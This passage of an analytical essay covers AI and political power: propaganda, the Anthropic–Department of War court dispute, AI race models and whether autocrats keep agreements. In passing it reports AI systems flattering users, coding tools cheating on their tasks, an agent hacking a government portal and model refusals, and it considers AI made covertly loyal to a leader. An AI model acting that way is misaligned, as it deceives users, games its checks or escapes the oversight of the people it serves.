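Leaders also use AI to make propaganda, much of it too absurd to deceive anyone. In October 2025 Donald Trump posted an AI-generated video of himself in a crown, dropping brown sludge on protesters from a fighter jet. A picture that the White House published in January 2026 was more troubling because it misrepresented a real person whom the government had just arrested after a protest at a church in Minnesota. It showed the lawyer Nekima Levy Armstrong apparently sobbing. Someone had altered the original, which a cabinet secretary had already posted and in which she looked composed. A White House spokesman responded that "the memes will continue".

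Nobody has shown that AI-generated images keep a leader in power. During Hungary's election campaign, Fidesz published an AI-generated video of a soldier's execution to suggest that the opposition would drag the country into war, and Fidesz lost the election. Leaders' opponents use the same tools. Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, has posted AI-generated pictures mocking Trump.

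A leader may benefit more easily from AI by dismissing real recordings as fake. In September 2025 a video circulated of objects falling from a White House window. Trump called it AI-generated, although his staff had reportedly already explained it as maintenance work, and he joked that if something really bad happened he might blame AI. A leader who can plausibly blame AI has less to fear from journalists with evidence against him.

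### The dispute between the US government and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, since 2024. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts of what followed. Anthropic let the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, use Claude for work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department demanded a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

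On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to drop its limits on Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and about an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. Hegseth's department then issued formal designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

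The Department mainly argues that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes this case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a company supplying essential software while keeping control over how the military lawfully uses it. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Department's technology chief, speaking more bluntly on CNBC in November. He said that Anthropic's terms rule out weapons development and battlefield management, so weapons makers cannot rely on its software. The restrictions he described are broader than the two in the undisputed facts.

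Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If so, a promise to use Claude only lawfully protects Americans less than it seems to. Anthropic also accused the government of punishing it for its public statements. It is established that the Department demanded every lawful use of Claude and that Anthropic was penalized for refusing, but the claim that the Department meant to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans remains an allegation.

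The two courts reached different results under different laws. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), from the American law firm Steptoe, and *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), from Mondaq, explain the differences.

| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, D.C., 25 September 2026 |
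|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose actions can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes | No |
| Why the Department acted | To retaliate for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Anthropic won a permanent injunction against the wider ban | The Department may exclude Anthropic from its contracts |

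Lin thought the Department's own conduct undermined its claim to fear sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to declare Claude essential to national security only days before he declared Anthropic a national security danger. Michael emailed Amodei on 4 March, after the formal designation, that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Anthropic also had no technical means to access, alter or shut down a model once the Department deployed it.

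The appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. As Steptoe explains, the majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and accepted that people might die if the model refused requests during an operation. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at another agency. Lin had found this unconvincing because that agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The majority also excused the Department for skipping procedures the law requires before an exclusion, calling the failure harmless.

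Both rulings still stood in late November 2026. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because that court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

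The dispute exposes weaknesses in the safeguards that Forethought proposes. The government could not rewrite Anthropic's terms, but it could punish the company for them and buy elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. Buying from several suppliers protects a government against a hidden loyalty in one of them, but it also makes it easier to drop a supplier that refuses its demands. The terms were also weak because Anthropic could not see what the Department asked Claude to do or enforce the limits technically.

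The next company may be less willing to resist. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that agencies might use the same power against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with the government's operational needs. Yet the Department has a point that companies should not be the ones to decide. Forethought counts the heads of AI companies among the people most likely to attempt a coup, so a democracy would be unwise to rely on them to restrain its army. If Congress prohibited both uses, "all lawful uses" would exclude them whichever company supplied the software.

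### A strong president and a voluntary accord

In September 2026, Trump said the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", Axios reported. A capable president could help protect against reckless companies or foreign attackers. But this approach wouldn't protect against misuse by the president, who would be the only check on their own conduct. It would also give every later president, however foolish, the same freedom.

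On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new official name for AI). CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports that the accord has "four layers of controls and audits" and that Trump called it "morally binding". According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, it is voluntary and seems to have no legal force.

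The accord may not restrain anyone, and its commitments apply only to the companies that make AI, not to the agencies that use it. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as the designers intended, and to try to stop their tools from hacking into other systems. Auditors might catch an agent like the one that broke into Australia's Medicare portal. But they could approve a system that its designers had deliberately made loyal to a president or a chief executive, because it would be working as intended.

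Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders include Michael, whose memorandum supplied the Department's case against Anthropic, and Scott Kupor, whose office manages the federal workforce. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also names Vice President JD Vance and Treasury secretary Scott Bessent. The Force will coordinate policy and deal with groups ranging from AI companies to religious organisations. El Cronista found no stated powers for it and no role in enforcing the accord, though Clayton has said it will consider what Congress could do. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, so it can restrain the president only if he consents.

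### Do the older checks still work?

Courts, elections and companies have constrained leaders more than these new arrangements have. When Lin first blocked the wider ban on Anthropic, the government complied with her order for more than five months, though it continued to defend the ban. Anthropic survived its punishment well enough to list on the Nasdaq in November. The military also found Claude hard to give up. According to CNBC, the Pentagon used it to support operations in the Iran war even after talks with the company collapsed.

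Courts are least help in wartime, when judges are most inclined to defer to the government. Wartime also worries Forethought most, because it expects armies to deploy AI with too little scrutiny then. In April 2026 the appeals court refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it refused because the judges would not lightly override the Department "during an active military conflict".

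AI's unreliability is another kind of check. A leader planning a coup needs forces that will act correctly the first time, in confused conditions that nobody has rehearsed. A soldier who misunderstands an order can ask about it, but a thousand copies of the same model may all make the same mistake. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas worried at a hearing in May that Claude might not work "in ways the government wants it to work". He meant this as a reason to let the Department exclude Claude, but a leader planning a coup would have the same worry. This protection will probably weaken as the technology improves. It also doesn't protect people whom unreliable AI wrongly identifies, because a leader can tolerate errors that harm others.

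Populism is a poor guide to who will misuse AI. Orbán and Trump both fit the definition of a populist leader, but they are only two cases, and they attract close attention. In 2025, Britain's Labour government, which is not populist by that definition, announced ten more live facial-recognition vans for police. In 2023, while the populist Giorgia Meloni was prime minister, Italy's parliament extended a moratorium on facial-recognition cameras in public places, with exceptions for law enforcement. Buying cameras is not in itself misuse, and a moratorium does not prove restraint elsewhere. But the legal limits on a leader, and whether anyone enforces them, are a better guide to misuse than the leader's rhetoric.

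The strongest counterargument is that the checks work through people, so they weaken as AI replaces people. Orbán left office after his defeat because officials counted the votes and the police would have obeyed his successor. Lin's order had force because civil servants carried it out. Yoon failed partly because his soldiers were slow to act. If software did these jobs and took its instructions from the leader, he could lose an election or a court case and ignore the result. The checks' past success would then be weak evidence that they would keep working.

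The reply is sound but incomplete, because the replacement would happen gradually. Legislatures would have to fund it, and courts could hear challenges to the contracts. Many of the people involved would know they were helping to replace themselves. At that stage they could still refuse, or insist on divided command and independent audits as conditions of helping. A war or other emergency could leave them little time to do so. Each step might also look like an ordinary purchase, such as software to process benefit claims or drones to guard a border, so they might not recognise when refusing would make a difference.

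## Why does fear of how a rival would use AI make it harder to agree on safety?

Courts and elections may restrain a leader at home, but foreign governments have no part in them and can only guess what he would do with much more powerful AI. If they are afraid enough of him getting it, they may take serious risks to build it first, even when every government would be better off if all were careful. Formal models show how much fear it takes for governments to run these risks. It is harder to establish how much of the fear comes from leaders' misuse of AI, and how much is professed because it is a convenient argument against regulation.

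### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

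Each team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, or fear of the rival's win. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out values of e above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose every team has chosen the same safety level s, and one of them considers lowering it by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning goes up by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, because a safe win pays 1 and a rival's safe win pays 1 − e. But the team had a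 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. When it gives less than 1, doubling e halves safety. Safety also falls as more teams join, because each team is less likely to win and so has less reason to worry about its own carelessness. A higher µ raises safety, because differences in skill then matter more than what a team could gain by skipping precautions.

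The results change when the teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, the weakest teams take the biggest risks. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader only has to worry about the runner-up, and its safety level equals its lead divided by e. With a lead of 0.2, for example, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 when e is 0.4, but only 0.25 when e is 0.8. The table shows the chance of disaster that the formulas give when µ = 1.

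| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

These percentages follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts, but greater enmity raises the danger in every column. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risks.

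### When a small lead decides everything

In this model the highest score always wins, although real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study a race between two states in which the weaker one sometimes wins. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, then:

chance that state 1 wins = 1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

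The parameter m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52.5% chance of winning when m is 1, 73% when m is 10 and more than 99% when m is 50. Races are usually more dangerous when m is high, because a small cut in safety then greatly raises a state's chance of winning.

Letting two states see each other's capabilities can make them safer or put them in more danger. If they learn that one is far ahead, both can relax, but if they learn that they are nearly level, both cut corners on safety. In the main example (µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9), openness is safer than secrecy when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is higher.

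The race to build intercontinental missiles illustrates the danger of secrecy. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet government might have prevented this race if it had credibly revealed what it could do. But the case tests their model only loosely, because building a lot of missiles isn't the same as skipping safety work on a new technology.

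Greater enmity does not make either state more careful in any version of the model. Enmity may be high because the states are already bitter rivals, or because the technology would give any winner enough power to threaten the loser. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider the case where autocracies mind disasters less than democracies do, a difference they assume rather than measure. A democracy then takes less care when competing with an autocracy than with another democracy, because it responds to its rival's corner-cutting by cutting corners too.

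*Safety Not Guaranteed*, which presents a related model, also finds that the strength of the rivalry matters. In a moderate rivalry, a state that is behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up, but if the two states are highly hostile and nearly level, the one that is behind cuts corners on safety.

### A two-government version

A simpler game shows why fear can defeat an agreement that both sides would prefer. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a result from any of these papers. Two governments each choose to be careful or to rush. As before, a government values its own safe win at 1, its rival's safe win at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. A careful government never causes a disaster. A government that rushes always beats a careful one, but if it wins, it causes a disaster with probability p. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning.

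| What happens | Payoff to one government | p = 0.2, e = 0.3 | p = 0.2, e = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 1 − e/2 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| It rushes alone | 1 − p | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Both rush | (1 − p)(1 − e/2) | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| It is careful and the other rushes | (1 − p)(1 − e) | 0.56 | 0.16 |

Mutual care is stable only if neither government gains by rushing alone. This requires 1 − e/2 to be at least 1 − p, so e can be at most 2p. With p = 0.2, the limit is 0.4. A government with e = 0.3 gets 0.85 from mutual care and 0.80 from rushing alone, so it takes care. With e = 0.8, it gets 0.60 from mutual care and 0.80 from rushing alone, so it rushes. The other government reasons the same way, so both rush and get 0.48 each instead of the 0.60 they would get from mutual care.

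Even at e = 0.3, a government that expects the other to rush does better to rush too (0.68, against 0.56 for being careful). With these numbers, it should be careful only if it is at least 71% confident that the other will be. The required confidence is only 21% at e = 0.1 but rises to near certainty as e approaches 0.4. Fear therefore makes an agreement depend more on trust, or on the ability to detect cheating, well before it makes agreement impossible.

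One frightened government is enough to make both rush. If one has e = 0.8 and the other has e = 0.3, the first rushes whatever the other does, and the second rushes because it knows this.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that rushing always wins. If a government that rushed alone won only 60% of the time, then at p = 0.2 neither government would gain by rushing alone, even with e = 1 (0.48 for rushing against 0.50 for care). Leaders who believe the race will have one decisive winner are therefore harder to bring to an agreement, even if they fear a rival's victory no more than other leaders do.

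### How misuse and accidents change the numbers

A leader's misuse of AI affects the game by changing his rival's e. If a neighbour's use of AI to track a minority raises a government's e from 0.3 to 0.5, care over safety collapses, even if the neighbour has no foreign ambitions and hasn't changed its own view of the race.

The race for the atomic bomb suggests that a country may take greater risks to beat a rival whose regime it fears. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that American officials feared a German bomb and presumably would not have taken the same risks to beat Britain. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to take the possibility of a bomb seriously, later said he would have done nothing to support it had he known that Germany would fail to build one. But the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat had become obvious, so a race can continue for reasons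 other than the fear that started it.

A shared belief in accident risk has the opposite effect. If both governments thought p was 0.5, the limit on e would rise to 1, and care could hold at any level of fear the game allows. But both would have to believe it. A government that took the risk seriously would still do better to rush if it expected a sceptical rival to rush, because its own care would not protect it from the rival's accident. With p = 0.5 and e = 0.8, it would then get 0.30 from rushing and 0.10 from care.

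Misuse could also make the accident problem worse. A disaster may do less political damage to a leader who has silenced journalists and opposition politicians, so he may not be deterred even if he accepts that p is high. This is one possible reason why regimes would differ in the way Emery-Xu and colleagues assume.

### What Americans fear about China

Some American officials describe a Chinese victory in terms close to e = 1. *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026) reports on a June event at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, where Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that "America is the superhero" and China the "supervillain". Senator Jim Banks called the contest "a moral race". In September Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this" (The Straits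 Times, *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*).

These remarks do not mention how China uses AI on its own people, but the Fox News opinion article *We could win the AI war* connects that use to the race. It describes surveillance systems that China exports and software that flagged Uyghurs for detention, and argues that the United States is right to race. It also warns that the systems Americans build to outcompete Beijing could erode their own freedom.

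The American intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment, published in March 2026, focuses more on China's power than on its repression. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* reports that the agencies called China the "most capable competitor" and said it aimed to displace the United States as the global leader in AI by 2030. Chinese repression probably adds to American fear, but the public statements don't show by how much.

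### What Chinese officials fear about the United States

Chinese officials mostly complain of domination and exclusion. Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries, still less dominated by contest* (2026) reports that Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, said in June that AI should not be "owned by major countries". *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026) quotes blunter remarks by Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Beijing think tank. He accused Washington of "weaponising and militarising AI" and said, "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance."

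These speakers represent the state or support its position, so their words are better evidence of Beijing's public line than of its private fears. None of them mentions Trump's use of AI against critics at home. If their complaints reflect what China's leaders believe, a more restrained American president would not reassure those leaders much, because they fear what American dominance would do to China.

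In September 2026 an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the Chinese response to it showed both countries' fears. Amodei argued for a global slowdown and said it would need China's cooperation, but also wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger". He therefore wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026) reports that Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

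Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted in the same Los Angeles Times article, said that each country wants to prevent the other from gaining a technological chokepoint over it. She asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power. Americans may see chip restrictions as protection against a dangerous rival winning the AI race, but in Beijing they look like an example of how the United States would act if it won.

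### Do competitors really cut corners?

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree with one another about whether speed is the danger. Most of them define artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly as AI that can do a wide range of important tasks at least as well as people.

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues that AI companies already cut corners because of competition. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors do so. In 2025 outside testers typically had between a few days and a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Better methods might explain some of the change, but Brundage argues that companies would then also fix, before release, more of the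 faults they knew about or could easily have found. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and users reported that widely available coding tools cheated on the problems they were given.

This is decent evidence that companies under pressure tolerate faults, but it has no comparison group. Newer models are also more complicated and have more users, so more faults would surface even without competition. The evidence also covers only companies. Governments might behave differently because they may fear for their survival if they lose a race, whereas a company would lose money.

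Some company leaders seem to be in the position of the two frightened governments. In September, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI all called on AI companies to slow frontier development. Leaders who keep racing while asking everyone to slow down may well prefer that all companies take care, but be unwilling to do so alone. They might also want a slowdown that preserves their companies' lead.

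Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, thinks the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI arrives. She bases this on the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe, because they cannot tell defence from preparation for attack. She points to the repeated crises between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1962, when neither knew much about the other's abilities or limits. A shorter period of uncertainty would leave less time for states to misread each other in this way. Once AGI existed, leaders could also use it to simulate a crisis and see how a rival might interpret their next move.

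Her argument depends on governments being able to follow each other's progress through measures such as test results and the amount of computing power in use. Emery-Xu and colleagues caution that this openness helps when rivals are far apart or a small lead matters little, but can be harmful when they are close and the race is decisive. Estimates in The Cipher Brief put the best open Chinese models three to seven months behind the leading American ones. If leaders believe a few months could decide the race, knowing exactly how close they are might make them more reckless.

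Kreps accepts that a government that reveals its progress could lose out to one that hides it. Her argument is less useful for preventing accidents, because her main concern is war through misunderstanding. A fast, open race could make such a war less likely while leaving developers less time to make their systems safe. A government that deeply feared its rival would also probably distrust a simulated forecast from the rival's AI.

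### How much would the winner win?

Trump told reporters in November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins," using his administration's name for AI. That belief may be wrong, and much of the danger in the models comes from beliefs like it.

Political scientist James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI would give its owner a decisive military advantage over a nuclear power. To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to find and destroy almost all of its enemy's nuclear weapons at once, using a plan never tested in real conditions. The enemy could guard against this by hiding weapons, using decoys or even smuggling bombs into the attacker's cities. If Fearon is right, neither China nor the United States has to fear conquest by the other, and a realistic e is well below 1. He still expects AGI to make terrorism and propaganda more dangerous.

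Other evidence suggests that winning the race would be less decisive. The Cipher Brief argues that a lead of a few months matters little militarily because armed forces take years to put new AI to use. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as pursuing several kinds of progress, partly because of official policy, whereas the models of the race have a single prize.

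These arguments help only if leaders believe them. Brundage warns that a government might attack first if it thought, even mistakenly, that a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. None of the race models described here includes the possibility that a government that expects to lose might attack rather than just skip safety tests, so they may understate the danger of fear.

### Is the fear real or an excuse?

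A leader can use a foreign threat to help defeat opponents at home. Bessent made his remark about "no day after tomorrow" while many Americans were objecting to new data centres near their homes, and The Straits Times thought he was aiming it at them. In late August Trump had warned that opposition to data centres could give China the upper hand.

Trump also objects to regulation for reasons unrelated to China. In November he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). He said he would accept "reasonable" rules, but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

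Costly actions are better evidence of fear than speeches. The US government limits chip sales to China even though this costs American companies money, and it tightened the limits again on 16 November. But The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also reports that Chinese buyers can still get licences for Nvidia's H200, a second-tier AI chip. A government that believed nothing else would matter if China won would be unlikely to let it buy any advanced chips. The policy makes more sense if the fear is real but moderate, or if officials disagree.

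Trump's claim that the United States leads in AI "by a lot" is also hard to reconcile with the idea that it cannot risk taking precautions. In the race models, a state with a large and well-known lead can be careful. He could answer that a lead of a few months might soon disappear, but that would mean the lead is not very large.

China's government also has reason to exaggerate. It wants access to advanced chips, so it gains by presenting American safety proposals as attempts at containment. Its suspicion may still be sincere, particularly when the same Americans propose safety talks and chip restrictions together.

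A leader's response to rules that don't weaken his position in the race would reveal more about whether his fear of a rival is sincere. Some agreements easily meet that condition. Bessent, for example, said the understanding that humans should take part in major military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". A better test would be a rule that costs companies money but doesn't help the rival, such as strict protection of model weights against theft. An American leader who fears China should welcome that rule, while one who is using China as an excuse for opposing safety rules would probably oppose it too.

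If money or political advantage is the real obstacle, reducing fear will not be enough. Suppose rushing brings a leader an extra benefit b, such as economic growth before an election, whatever happens later. Both governments will then be careful only if e is at most 2(p − b). With p = 0.2, a benefit of b = 0.1 lowers this limit from 0.4 to 0.2, so a government with e = 0.3 that would have been careful now rushes. A rival that stopped misusing AI might lower e, but it would not change b.

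## Do authoritarian and populist leaders keep international agreements?

Governments would gain little from an AI agreement if they could not believe each other's promises, even if they did not fear each other much. The evidence does not support simply ranking democracies as more trustworthy partners than autocracies, though democracies often present themselves that way. Personalist rulers look riskier than other autocrats, at least on nuclear weapons. The largest study of withdrawals from international organisations finds no systematic link with populism. Democracies sometimes abandon agreements because an election has changed who is in charge.

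### Why a leader would keep a promise

In 1994 James Fearon, the political scientist who doubts that AGI would let its owner defeat a nuclear power, described what scholars now call audience costs. These are the penalties a leader suffers at home for making a public commitment and then backing down. Fearon was writing about threats in military crises, where a government has more reason to believe a threat if the leader who made it would suffer for not carrying it out. The same reasoning applies to promises. A leader who cares only about consequences keeps a promise when:

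gain from breaking it < chance of exposure × (penalty at home + penalty abroad)

The table uses invented numbers and a gain of 3.

| Situation | Chance of exposure | Penalty at home | Penalty abroad | Expected penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable leader, breach easy to see | 0.9 | 5 | 2 | 6.3 | Keeps it |
| Accountable leader, breach easy to hide | 0.3 | 5 | 2 | 2.1 | Breaks it |
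| Unaccountable leader, breach easy to see | 0.9 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 | Breaks it |
| The same, with a harsher foreign penalty | 0.9 | 0 | 5 | 4.5 | Keeps it |
| Accountable leader whose voters dislike the agreement | 0.9 | −3 | 5 | 1.8 | Breaks it |

Elections deter leaders from breaking agreements only if voters find out about the breach and object to it. If voters dislike the agreement, the leader gains support by breaking it. Foreign governments can make up for weak accountability at home, but only if they punish breaches harshly enough to deter them.

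Legislators, judges or party elders may be able to stop a leader from breaking a promise, even when he would gain by breaking it. This protects an international agreement only if they can block withdrawal, and American law often gives them more power over joining an agreement than over leaving one. The Senate must approve a treaty by a two-thirds majority, but presidents have repeatedly withdrawn from treaties without seeking its approval. Congress made an exception for NATO, the Western military alliance, in 2023, when it barred presidents from leaving without its consent.

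Leaders who expect to stay in office longer also have more reason to keep an agreement. Suppose an agreement is worth 1 a year to a leader while it lasts, and cheating would bring him 3 immediately but end the agreement. If he has a 90% chance of surviving each year in office, he can expect nine more years of benefits, so he does better to comply. If the chance is 50%, he can expect only one more year, so he does better to cheat. This gives a secure autocrat more reason to comply than a leader who may soon be replaced. Xi Jinping has led China since 2012, while the American presidency has changed hands three times. But an autocrat who fears a coup also expects less time in office, and he may lose his freedom or his life along with his job.

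### Autocrats with and without an audience

Dictators can face audience costs too. In *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008), the political scientist Jessica Weeks set out three conditions under which they do. Groups at home must be able and willing to act together against the leader, they must disapprove of his backing down, and foreigners must be able to see that these groups could punish him. A regime whose party leadership can remove the general secretary may meet all three conditions without elections.

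Weeks tested the idea on military disputes and found that democracies signalled their resolve no better than most kinds of authoritarian regime. The exceptions included personalist regimes and some monarchies, where the ruler can stop the elite from organising against him. New democracies also did worse. But the historian Marc Trachtenberg later examined about a dozen great-power crises and found little sign that audience costs had decided them. Weeks's evidence also concerns threats, and a leader whose threats are believable may still cheat on a treaty.

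Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez studied cooperation more directly in 2014, using a large database of events extracted by software from news reports. They found that single-party regimes, whose leaders are more accountable and less free to change policy suddenly, cooperated more than personalist ones. This fits Weeks's account. However, events such as friendly visits and offers of aid count as cooperation in such data, so the result is only indirect evidence about who keeps promises.

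### Personalist rulers and the bomb

Nuclear weapons are a harder test because the stakes are higher and the work is secret. Most earlier studies had found that democracies and autocracies were about equally likely to seek them. *Making it Personal* (Way and Weeks 2012), a draft of an article published in 2014, argued that this comparison hid large differences among autocracies.

They classified regimes as personalist or not using questions such as whether the leader personally controlled the security forces and whether the top party body merely approved his decisions. By this measure, China was personalist under Mao but not under Jiang Zemin. They compared regimes in each year from 1946 to 2009, using two lists of nuclear weapons programmes because historians disagree about when some programmes began. Personalist regimes were pursuing the bomb in 7% of their years on one list and 5.4% on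 the other, compared with 2.1% and 2.7% for all other regimes.

Personalist regimes might also differ from others in wealth, military strength or the number of neighbours they have to worry about. When Way and Weeks controlled for these differences and left out countries with very small economies, the odds that a personalist regime was pursuing nuclear weapons were still about five or six times as high as for other regimes. They left past conflicts out of their main models because personalist rulers get into more of them, so controlling for conflict would also remove part of the effect of personalist rule. The result held when they added measures of past conflict, and when they excluded North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya one at a time.

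Some of this difference arises because personalist regimes are bad at building bombs. Libya tried and failed for 33 years, and each of those years adds to the difference. Way and Weeks therefore also looked only at when programmes began. In their basic model, a personalist regime was about 2.5 times as likely to start one in any given year. But the two lists contain only 17 and 15 starts, and in some versions of the model the result is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

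One explanation for why personalist rulers seek nuclear weapons is that they have an unusual motive and few people to stop them. Such a ruler fears that foreigners will overthrow him, but if he builds a strong army to prevent this, the army might overthrow him first. Nuclear weapons deter foreigners, and the scientists who build them are unlikely to stage a coup. He can also spend a large share of a poor country's income on the weapons and put up with sanctions that would force another leader from office.

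Some countries that sought nuclear weapons had never promised not to. India and Israel, both democracies, built them without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have agreed not to acquire them. Iraq under Saddam Hussein and Libya under Muammar Gaddafi sought nuclear weapons while they were members. Way and Weeks also cite research suggesting that democracies comply with the treaty more reliably once they join. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that personalist rulers are less likely to keep this one kind of promise, though it comes from a small number of countries.

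### Do populists walk out?

Populist leaders often say that international bodies serve a foreign elite, but neither populism nor nationalism is systematically linked with withdrawal from international organizations. The best evidence for this comes from *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026), a policy brief based on their 2025 book, *Exit from International Organizations*. Using news reports and archives, the brief counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, and the rate has not risen in recent years. Populism and nationalism contributed to some of these withdrawals, but many populist governments never leave any organization.

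The governments most likely to leave an international organization had policies far from those of other members, or were losing power relative to them. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas see withdrawal mainly as a bargaining tactic, which a country in decline has reason to use early, while it still has some leverage. By some calculations, about 90% of threats to leave are not carried out. In 2018, for example, Donald Trump threatened to take the United States out of the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail, but withdrew the threat after winning lower costs for his country. About half of the countries that do leave later return.

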